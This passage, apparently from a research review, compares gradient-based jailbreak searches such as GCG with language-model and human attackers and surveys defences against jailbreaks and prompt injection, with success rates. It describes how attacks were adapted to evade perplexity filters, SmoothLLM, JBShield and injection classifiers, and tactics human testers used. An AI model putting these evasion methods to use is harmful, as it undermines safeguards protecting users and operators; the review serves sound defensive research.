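Probe sampling, in the last row, uses a small model to discard unpromising candidates before the target model evaluates them. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) reports that this makes GCG 3.5 to 4.1 times faster on Llama 2, and up to 6.3 times faster when combined with another technique. Li and colleagues also measured a fourfold speedup, but their success rate fell by almost 9 percentage points.

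The most dramatic results came from I-GCG, in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024). On 50 requests to Llama 2, it raised success from 54% to 100% and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 55. The team tested its three changes separately:

| Change to GCG | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
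| Target sentence also describes the answer as harmful | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens can change in one step | 72% | 418 |
| Search starts from a suffix that worked on an easier request | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

Nearly all the speed comes from starting with a better suffix. An attacker first has to find that suffix with a slower search, but the extra computing matters little when the attacker reuses the suffix for many requests.

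These gains didn't carry over to newer models. When Li and colleagues ran both attacks with the same budget, I-GCG beat GCG on Llama 2 by 89.6% to 58.2%, but did worse than GCG on all four newer models, including Qwen3.5, where it scored 58.2% to GCG's 77.9%. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to choose their own starting suffixes for the newer models, so their results may understate how well I-GCG can perform. Still, Jia and colleagues developed I-GCG largely on Llama 2, and its improvement over GCG seems to have been partly specific to that model.

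### Model size and how to count success

Tan and colleagues suggest that GCG also works less well on larger models. They ran the attack ten times per request on three models, using requests from AdvBench and requests for harmful code. GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Model | Parameters | AdvBench | Code requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
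| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Attack success falls as model size rises, but size may not be the only cause, because the models come from three companies with different approaches to safety training. To keep the computing manageable, the team also ran only 100 tests per step for 200 steps, about a thirteenth of GCG's total. Larger models might need a longer search.

Reasoning is another likely cause. gpt-oss writes out its thinking before it answers, and the other two models don't. Li and colleagues tested this effect separately in Qwen3.5, where users can switch reasoning on and off. At the same model size, GCG succeeded 77.9% of the time with reasoning off and 30.5% with it on.

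Comparisons within one family of models are better evidence about the effect of size. Hayase and colleagues found that larger versions of Vicuna were harder to attack, but even the largest was easier to attack than the smallest Llama 2. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested Pythia models of many sizes. On four tasks, including spotting spam, extra computing generally helped attackers less against larger models, but on two others size made almost no difference. Size therefore seems to offer some protection, but probably less than safety training or reasoning.

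Tan and colleagues' test for refusal phrases overstated success on Llama 3.2, as it had on Qwen2.5. The test put the success rate on AdvBench at 68.7%, while GPT-4o put it at 39.9%. The test was useless for gpt-oss, which rarely produced such phrases in its reasoning. The test can also make a new variant of an attack look better than it is. When the team tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix in the hope of finding a better one later, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 68.7% to 73.6% by the refusal-phrase test. By GPT-4o's judgment, it fell from 39.9% to 37.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

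### Cheaper searches or new targets

The timing is evidence against lower computing requirements as the cause of renewed use. Projected gradient descent, probe sampling, I-GCG and Faster-GCG all first appeared between February and October 2024, and researchers' confidence in token searches continued to fall afterwards. Some who used GCG in 2025 did not adopt a faster version. Tan and colleagues and *SECA* both reduced the computing needed by running fewer tests instead.

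The computing these attacks need helps keep research on them going, because researchers can try to reduce it. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes suffix tokens that contribute little, and *Breadth Beats Depth* also reports saving time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* speeds up the gradient calculation, but this can save only a small part of a standard step, because GCG computes one gradient for every 512 candidate suffixes it tests.

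The arrival of new models to attack is a better explanation, especially for 2023, when GCG needed published weights to break a chatbot. For 2025 and 2026, it explains people's choice of models better than their return to the method, because researchers also had open-weight chatbots with safety training throughout 2024, when the method was losing its standing. The new models also don't offer a reliable way to attack closed ones. Li and colleagues' suffixes from Qwen3.5 worked 21.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, but only 5.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.6% on GPT-5-mini.

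## Tests against defences

Within three months of GCG's publication, researchers had found defences that cut its success rate on Vicuna from 98% to almost nothing. Most of these early results came from testing a defence on suffixes that GCG had optimised against the undefended model. They show that the defence stops those suffixes, but a real attacker can start again with the defence in mind. Researchers test for this with adaptive attacks, which they design or tune for the particular defence. A defence is robust only if it survives strong adaptive attacks, and most of the defences that beat standard GCG later failed that test. Researchers broke them with modified token searches or with readable text written by a language model or a person.

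### Perplexity filters

The obvious defence against GCG is to reject gibberish. If a language model gives each token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. Suppose a question has 30 such tokens and an attacker adds 10 more, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 95, low enough that the prompt might pass for unusual prose, but the perplexity of the last ten tokens is 10,000. A windowed filter therefore scores short stretches of the text separately.

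In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the thresholds so that every AdvBench request passed without a suffix. Almost none passed once GCG's suffixes were added. The team then added low perplexity to GCG's objective, but the attack could rarely achieve both goals. At the highest perplexity weight at which the attack still had any effect, only 20% of suffixes got through the windowed filter.

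The windowed filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter used alone. They blamed the failure of their adaptive attack on the weakness of existing text searches, and wrote that this might change quickly or might not.

The next month, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, described a gradient search that produces readable suffixes. (The genetic algorithm of the same name is a different attack.) They noticed that readable tokens rarely make a shortlist based only on the gradient, so applying a perplexity penalty afterwards does little to make the suffix readable. Their program uses readability both to make the shortlist and to choose from it, and it writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time.

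On Vicuna, a perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary prompts cut GCG's success rate from 96% to 0%. The rate for GCG with a perplexity penalty fell from 87% to 21%, but the rate for the readable suffixes stayed at 88%. The suffixes' perplexity was 12, while the median for ordinary users' prompts was 126, so any threshold low enough to block the suffixes would also have blocked most ordinary prompts. These rates count a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase, a method the team found overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

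Gibberish can pass a filter if the search takes the filter into account. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from counts of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a huge collection of text. It stopped practically all unmodified suffixes from GCG and from the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The team then restricted both searches to tokens that would pass. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate fell only from 28% without the filter to 24% with it, and the rate for random search, which also uses a handwritten template, fell from 89% to 82%. PAIR, an early attack that uses a language model to write fluent prompts, stayed at 13%.

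This filter was lenient, letting through 99.9% of normal text. When the team set it to pass only 95%, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. A stricter filter can therefore give real protection, but it also blocks more of what ordinary users write. Even the lenient version rejected 29% of requests translated into German and 69% of those in Finnish.

Boreiko and colleagues say that the failed adaptive attacks of 2023 had created "a false sense of security". Their own first attempts to adapt random search were also weak, and they settled on a better one after talking to its inventors. An adaptive attack may therefore fail only because nobody has tried hard enough.

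### Damaging the suffix

Another defence against GCG is to alter the prompt before it reaches the model. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each request, which usually removed the adversarial suffix. The attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix, but the quality of answers to ordinary requests dropped by 10% to 15%. To show how an attacker might respond, the team used GCG to find a prompt that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, write out a ten-token adversarial string exactly. But this requires the paraphraser's weights, which an outsider normally wouldn't have.

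The best-known defence of this kind is SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, based on the discovery that GCG's suffixes are fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters usually ruins it. The defence works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, for example ten.
2. Change a small percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and check whether each reply complies with a harmful request.
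4. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agrees with it.

If the random changes ruin the attack in each copy with probability α, and there are N copies, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies, the defence works 94% of the time when α = 0.8, but only 6% of the time when α = 0.2. Voting makes a fragile attack almost always fail, but it can make a sturdy attack succeed more often than it would on a single altered copy.

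SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Robey and colleagues also proved a guarantee, assuming that a suffix fails if and only if at least a certain number of its characters change. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG can't compute a gradient through the defence's random character changes, so they optimised suffixes against a stand-in that allowed gradients, then tried them on the real defence. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. But GCG's suffixes often fail to transfer, so this result may reflect the use of a stand-in rather than the strength of the defence.

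The defence also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Running the extra copies also takes more compute on every request, including harmless ones, whereas an attacker can run a GCG search once and reuse the suffix.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, tested these defences against several attacks. It also tested erase-and-check, which deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety classifier on each shortened version. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna.

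| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Random search with a handwritten prompt | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

The benchmark reused prompts made for the undefended model, which its paper describes as possibly the simplest type of evaluation. Still, the results in the table suggest why people lost interest in GCG. GCG beat PAIR without a defence, but two defences that take little compute stopped GCG almost completely and did much less to PAIR. Someone attacking a defended chatbot without time to adapt GCG would do better with readable prompts like PAIR's.

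The same results make the defences look narrow. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 publicly available jailbreaks in ordinary language on six open-weight models. The perplexity filter detected none of them in 3,000 trials, and random character changes made some attacks more successful, even though the attacks weren't adapted to the defences. The defences had relied on features of GCG's suffixes that ordinary language doesn't share.

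### Blocking published strings

Companies with closed models could also block the suffixes that Zou and colleagues had published. In August 2023, Wired reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had done so, but hadn't found a way to stop such attacks in general (Knight, 2023). Zico Kolter, one of GCG's inventors, sent the magazine new strings that worked on ChatGPT and on Google's chatbot Bard, and said the team had thousands more.

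Blocking should work better against handwritten jailbreaks, because people write them slowly and post the good ones online. The handwritten template in the table above succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and *JailbreakBench* considers it likely that OpenAI had patched it. But the template also failed every time on Llama 2, where no such patch was possible, so better safety training could instead explain why it failed on the GPT models.

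### Training the model, and a second use for token attacks

Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. With image classifiers, they generate new attacks throughout training and teach the model to withstand them. GCG was too slow for this in 2023, so Jain and colleagues trained on attacks that people had written. GCG still succeeded against the resulting models at least 95% of the time.

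Circuit Breakers is a 2024 defence whose developers include Kolter and two other inventors of GCG. It trains the model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful text, so that the answer breaks down however the attacker words the request. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that two other researchers later broke both released models on every request by altering the vectors that represent the input. Nobody can type such an attack into a chatbot, so the result shows that the training left a weakness, but not that any string of tokens can exploit it.

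Two other training-based defences, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, address prompt injection. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the user's instruction and the outside text in separate marked sections and trains the model to follow only the instruction. Meta-SecAlign is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions planted in the data it processes.

Defences like these gave token searches a second use. In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that white-box jailbreaks of open-weight models were uninteresting, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. This argument doesn't apply to prompt injection. An attacker can't retrain someone else's email assistant, but if it runs on an open-weight model, they can download the same weights and use them to optimise an injection to hijack it.

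Developers of injection defences have therefore used token searches as tests. *Data Sentinel* reported that its detector for injected text missed almost no GCG attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter on emails that its model retrieves. The filter worked very well against a search that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against one that produces readable text. The report warns that web addresses, code and mathematics have high perplexity, so a filter may reject innocent emails. More recently, *Claudini* used token searches designed by AI agents to attack Meta-SecAlign.

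### Twelve defences in October 2025

The largest set of adaptive tests comes from Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. They drew on four families of attack:

- Gradient search, for which they used GCG as originally published.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes a prompt, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts the model to favour the prompts that scored well.
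- Evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising prompts so far, using feedback from the target.
- People, in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They tested jailbreaks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and most prompt injections on AgentDojo, where an AI agent handles simulated emails, calendars and messages.

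| Defence | What it does | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside text | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Evolutionary | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | GCG | 96% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Diverts harmful internal activity | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
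| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Evolutionary | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Evolutionary | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Evolutionary | 90% |
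| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a different task and looks for the same actions | Evolutionary | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

(The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four classifiers are for agents that run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama 3.3.)

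Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Meta-SecAlign's training did slow the search a little. The search typically needed 37 queries to find its first successful injection, compared with 14 on ordinary Llama 3.3.

A few results were better for the defender. With PIGuard, the search succeeded 71% of the time, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defence. Results also varied by model. On GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but didn't test this. They also warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differ.

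The team compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of model, task and defence that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. But the contest had hundreds of entrants, and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Individual attempts usually failed. For instance, only about 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini when Prompt Sandwiching protected it.

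The results for gradient attacks are harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues call these attacks "still unreliable", but GCG, run without any special modifications, had a 96% success rate against RPO, almost as high as the 98% for reinforcement learning. RPO was also the only defence on which they used GCG, so the paper doesn't show it failing against any of the other 11. GCG wasn't an option for some of these, because nobody outside Google can compute gradients for Gemini. But the team could have tried it on Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, whose developers had all released weights.

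The researchers' verdict on gradient attacks is based instead on the general difficulty of searching through text, where small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They also have more experience than most, since Carlini, who ran the gradient experiments, is one of GCG's inventors. It's reasonable to take their advice on which attack to try first. But the experiments are much stronger evidence that the defences were weak than that gradient attacks are weak.

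The attacks that replaced GCG also kept part of it. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack scored each prompt by how probable it made the target phrase, which is what GCG's token-forcing loss measures. But it used a language model to rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single tokens as GCG does.

### JBShield

A more recent case gives stronger evidence that a tuned version of GCG can still find flaws in a defence. JBShield examines a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt and scores how harmful the request seems and how much the prompt resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, even for versions of GCG modified to evade it.

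Derya and Sunar tried again in May 2026. Simple changes to GCG's loss didn't reliably get past JBShield's detector, but they used what they learned from each failure to design a version that did. It lowers the harmfulness score and makes the model less likely to refuse, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. Across five configurations it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, and 53.4% in the best one. Against the full system, which also tries to make the model's reply safe, it succeeded 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples didn't fix the problem.

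Standard GCG would have made JBShield look more robust than it was, and the developers' own modified versions of GCG did. The attack that worked used the same token-swapping search with a better loss. Choosing that loss required people who understood both the defence and recent research on refusals.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks activity related to refusal at several layers of the model and several positions in the prompt. Their best adaptive attack, which used full knowledge of the defence, succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. Most defences do much worse under adaptive attack. But JBShield's developers had also attacked their own defence and found no weakness, so the 7% figure will be more convincing once other people have tried to break the replacement.

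## Comparisons with human and language-model attackers

Defences such as perplexity filters gave attackers a reason to write fluent prompts, but fluent prompts aren't always more effective. On open-weight models without such defences, token searches did at least as well as the language-model attackers of 2023 and 2024, and they stayed ahead when both had to pass a lenient filter. Language-model attackers drew interest because they worked on closed models and needed only a few dozen messages. Skilled people later broke defences that had stopped almost every automated attack, although the people had several advantages over the programs.

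### How language-model attackers work

Less than three months after GCG appeared, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, in which one language model attacks another. (Robey also led the work on SmoothLLM.) PAIR repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model reads instructions that describe the goal and suggest an approach, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, then writes a prompt.
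2. The target model replies, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge model decides whether the reply complies.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker model reviews the whole exchange, notes what to improve and writes a new prompt.

The cooking website's chatbot refuses to explain the tides. To get around this, the attacker model might start by claiming to be a teacher. When the chatbot replies that it only discusses food, the attacker model might ask when to gather mussels and why the best time changes every day.

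Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. For each request, they ran 30 conversations of up to three prompts each, so the target received at most 90 prompts.

Two months later, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model discards the weak ones before they reach the target. The next round branches from the prompts that drew the most promising replies. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. Pruning mainly reduced the number of queries, while branching mattered most for success. Without branching, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

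OpenAI has since replaced these models many times, but the scores help explain why researchers changed methods. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted an attack that ran without human help, needed no access to weights and produced readable prompts. They argued that such an attack would show that keeping a model's details secret doesn't protect it. GCG could attack GPT-4 only with prompts found on other models. Chao and colleagues took PAIR and GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on other models. On GPT-4, 27% of PAIR's prompts worked, compared with 4% of GCG's. On GPT-3.5, GCG's did slightly better, at 57% to 52%.

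PAIR also needed far fewer queries than GCG. Chao and colleagues report that it broke Vicuna on 88% of requests with an average of ten queries per success, while GCG broke it on 56% with 256,000. PAIR is more efficient, but by a smaller factor than the ratio of these query counts. The GCG figure is the full budget for a standard search, and GCG can often break Vicuna much sooner. Each GCG query is also only one quick calculation of the loss, usually run in a large batch on the attacker's own hardware, while a PAIR query requires the target to write a reply of up to 150 tokens and two other models to write and judge text. Running time is a better basis for comparison. PAIR took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents per jailbreak, whereas a standard GCG search takes several minutes to hours.

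In the same experiment, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 2% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on the same model. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak, but in their check it missed 47% of the replies that human annotators considered jailbroken. The two papers also used different requests. Because scores varied so much between papers, comparing GCG's score from one with PAIR's score from another was almost pointless.

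### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attacks comparable. They found at least nine incompatible ways of testing in earlier work, and showed that changing only the length of the replies could shift a measured success rate by up to 30%. Their benchmark has 400 harmful text requests, a fixed reply length and a model trained to judge the replies. The team, which included GCG co-author Andy Zou, used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

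| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 67.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 69.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| R2D2, 7 billion parameters | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 22.0% (transfer) | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Published average | 54.3% | 40.7% | 45.2% |
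| Average on the 19 models that all three attacked directly | 54.3% | 45.7% | 51.2% |

The published averages exaggerate GCG's lead. GCG's average leaves out closed models because GCG can't run on them, while the averages for PAIR and TAP include eight, several of which were hard to break. GCG's lead over TAP falls from nine percentage points to three when the averages cover only the 19 models that all three methods attacked directly.

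HarmBench also includes a version of TAP that writes prompts against GPT-4 and reuses them on other models. Those prompts average 53.6% on the same 19 models, about the same as GCG, although TAP had not optimised them for any of those models. The usual version of TAP may have done worse because Mazeika and colleagues saved money by using Mixtral, an open-weight model, to judge its attempts, while the transfer version used GPT-4. An attacker with a good judge could therefore match GCG, on average, using readable text and without access to the model's weights.

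GCG's clearest advantage was on the Llama 2 models, which were among the most robust in the comparison. It succeeded at least twice as often as PAIR or TAP on every size. Its worst result was on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically to resist it. Running GCG from scratch throughout training would have taken too long, so they kept a pool of 180 suffixes and improved a few of them by five steps at a time as the model learned. The training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Comparing R2D2 with Zephyr, an ordinary chatbot built from the same base model, gives a rough measure of the training's effect. Testing only with GCG would have made R2D2 seem far more robust than it was, because GCG's success rate was 69.5% on Zephyr and 5.5% on R2D2, while TAP's was 66.5% and 60.8%.

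### Equal perplexity and equal costs

HarmBench lets each attack produce whatever text it likes, so GCG might owe its lead to gibberish that a filter would catch. Boreiko and colleagues removed that advantage by requiring every attack to pass their filter for improbable pairs of tokens. They used 300 HarmBench requests on ten open-weight models, all running with a safety prompt written for Llama 2. After the team had adapted each attack to the filter, the average success rates were:

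| Attack | How it finds prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Swaps tokens at random, inside a handwritten template | 82% |
| GCG | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten prompts | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% |
| BEAST | Adds likely tokens one by one and keeps the best strings | 10% |

GCG beat PAIR on nine of the ten models. The token searches therefore didn't depend on extreme gibberish.

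Boreiko and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, which allows a comparison across different hardware. Random search still had the highest success rate for a given amount of computing, though its handwritten template helped. The order of GCG and PAIR is less certain because each attack had its own stopping rule, so the averages in the table compare them after different amounts of computing.

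The ranking does change if attacks are compared by the number of messages they send to the target. An attacker using someone else's service has to pay for each message and may lose the account after sending too many suspicious ones. PAIR can finish within a limit of 90 messages, but random search usually can't because it may need thousands. GCG can't run on such a service at all because it needs the model's weights. Token searches therefore suit someone who has the weights and a graphics card, while language-model attackers suit someone with an ordinary account.

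The amount of computation an attack needs also affects how safe a defence appears. On Llama 2, random search needed a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations without a filter and 5.2 × 10¹⁶ with the token-pair filter. With a filter that used Llama 2 itself to measure perplexity, it needed 2.3 × 10¹⁷, nearly seven times as many as without a filter. Success fell from 90% to 62% with either filter. A tester with a small compute budget could therefore conclude that the Llama 2 filter was much safer than the token-pair filter, when it had only increased the computation needed to find the same attacks.

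### People with half an hour

By August 2024, several defences had reduced the success of automated attacks to a few per cent. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still get past them. The attackers were experienced professionals, and most had tested at least three leading language models before the models' release. (The researchers worked mainly at the data company Scale AI and are not the team behind Faster-GCG.)

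The attackers used an ordinary chat window, with no access to weights or probabilities. Each had 30 minutes per request and could send unlimited messages. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The team used 240 requests from HarmBench and three openly available defences, all applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: the released Circuit Breakers model, LAT and DERTA. LAT trains a model to behave well even when something disturbs its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

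| Attacker | Circuit Breakers | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |

People beat the combined automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points. Their successful attempts took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. They also succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan on which automated attacks had a reported success rate of 0% in earlier tests. Li and colleagues didn't run those earlier tests, and warn that the settings may have differed.

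The comparison favoured people. Each automated attack could send the target only one prompt per attempt, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one message. The programs also ran with HarmBench's default settings, and nobody adapted them to the defences. The lack of adaptation probably mattered a great deal, since the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded on every request to Circuit Breakers.

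Other differences favoured the programs. GCG and AutoPrompt could use the weights, and the team applied a stricter test to people, whose successes had to satisfy human reviewers and then GPT-4o. Human testing also costs more, by "orders of magnitude" according to the team. A single half-hour attempt at each of the 240 requests takes up to 120 hours of skilled work. The study shows that the defences were much weaker than standard automated tests had suggested, but the team says it doesn't establish that people are better attackers in general.

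Comments from the attackers suggest why they did so well. Some noticed that Circuit Breakers made the model produce gibberish when particular words appeared, so they first agreed with the model on substitute words. Another had relied on a game of opposites against Cygnet, found that LAT was almost immune to it, and switched to asking for a "trolling" tone. Each adapted the attack to the defence during the conversation, whereas GCG keeps minimising the same loss even when the defence has made that loss irrelevant.

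### Language-model attackers in 2026

Newer language-model attackers can also hold a conversation with the target. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and some advice on persuasion, then let each talk to nine target models for up to ten turns. The attackers received no special training or further help. They mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical scenarios.

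The headline success rate is 97.14%, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, repeats it as the overall rate. It doesn't mean that 97% of conversations succeeded. There were 70 harmful requests and 36 pairings of attacker and target, and Hagendorff and colleagues counted a request as a success if at least one pairing produced a reply with the highest harm score. That happened for 68 of the 70. The results for individual targets are more informative:

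| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker got the highest harm score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Success also varied by attacker. DeepSeek-R1 drew a reply with the maximum harm score from at least one target on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.9%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. Reasoning seems to have helped. When the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, only four of 900 replies received the maximum score, and the average harm score was less than half of DeepSeek-R1's.

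This makes jailbreaking possible for someone who can't run a token search or think of a good pretext. But the study doesn't show that these attackers are stronger than GCG or PAIR, because it tested neither. All the targets date from 2024 or 2025. In a small test of a simple defence, which added a fixed reminder to each message to refuse harmful requests, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 attempts succeeded.

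Other researchers train the attacker instead of relying on instructions. The survey describes "investigator agents", models trained by reinforcement learning to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Some have only a billion parameters but can jailbreak much larger models. This work continued in 2026. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes an automated system for testing prompt injections, cites three papers from that year with "reinforcement learning" in their titles. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker by self-play. Training an attacker takes a lot of computing at the start, as does finding a universal suffix, but the trained model can then quickly write readable attacks for new targets.

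One attack can also combine the two approaches. *AB jailbreaking* (April 2026) uses a language model to rewrite a harmful request in several ways, a judge to keep the best versions, and a program to optimise a suffix for each. On five open-weight models with 7 billion parameters, at least one version worked for an average of 93% of requests, while a single version worked 55.7% of the time. The models were old (they included Vicuna and Llama 2), so the result is weak evidence of how well the combination would work on current models.

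### Evidence from practice

Professional product testers have had little reason to start with gradient-based attacks. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says its testers aim to imitate real attacks on whole systems, not just the model. One of its eight lessons is that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients. This is good evidence about what worked for one large company, but Microsoft didn't compare token searches with handwritten attacks on the same tasks.

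The best-known version of this argument, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" by Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry, predates GCG. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect network intruders, on the grounds that intruders don't have the detector's weights and usually can't send it test queries. That reason applies less well to products built on open-weight language models.

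Researchers carried out the known attacks on real systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from a public catalogue, and noted that academics had performed some of them without malice, occasionally on systems in production. Researchers were also behind the documented uses of token searches against commercial chatbots, including the GCG team's tests on ChatGPT and the prompt injections that Labunets and colleagues optimised against Gemini. Outside chatbots, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) ran a GCG-style search on a malware detector in commercial use. In response to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, the paper suggested that they could run much the same search with random changes.

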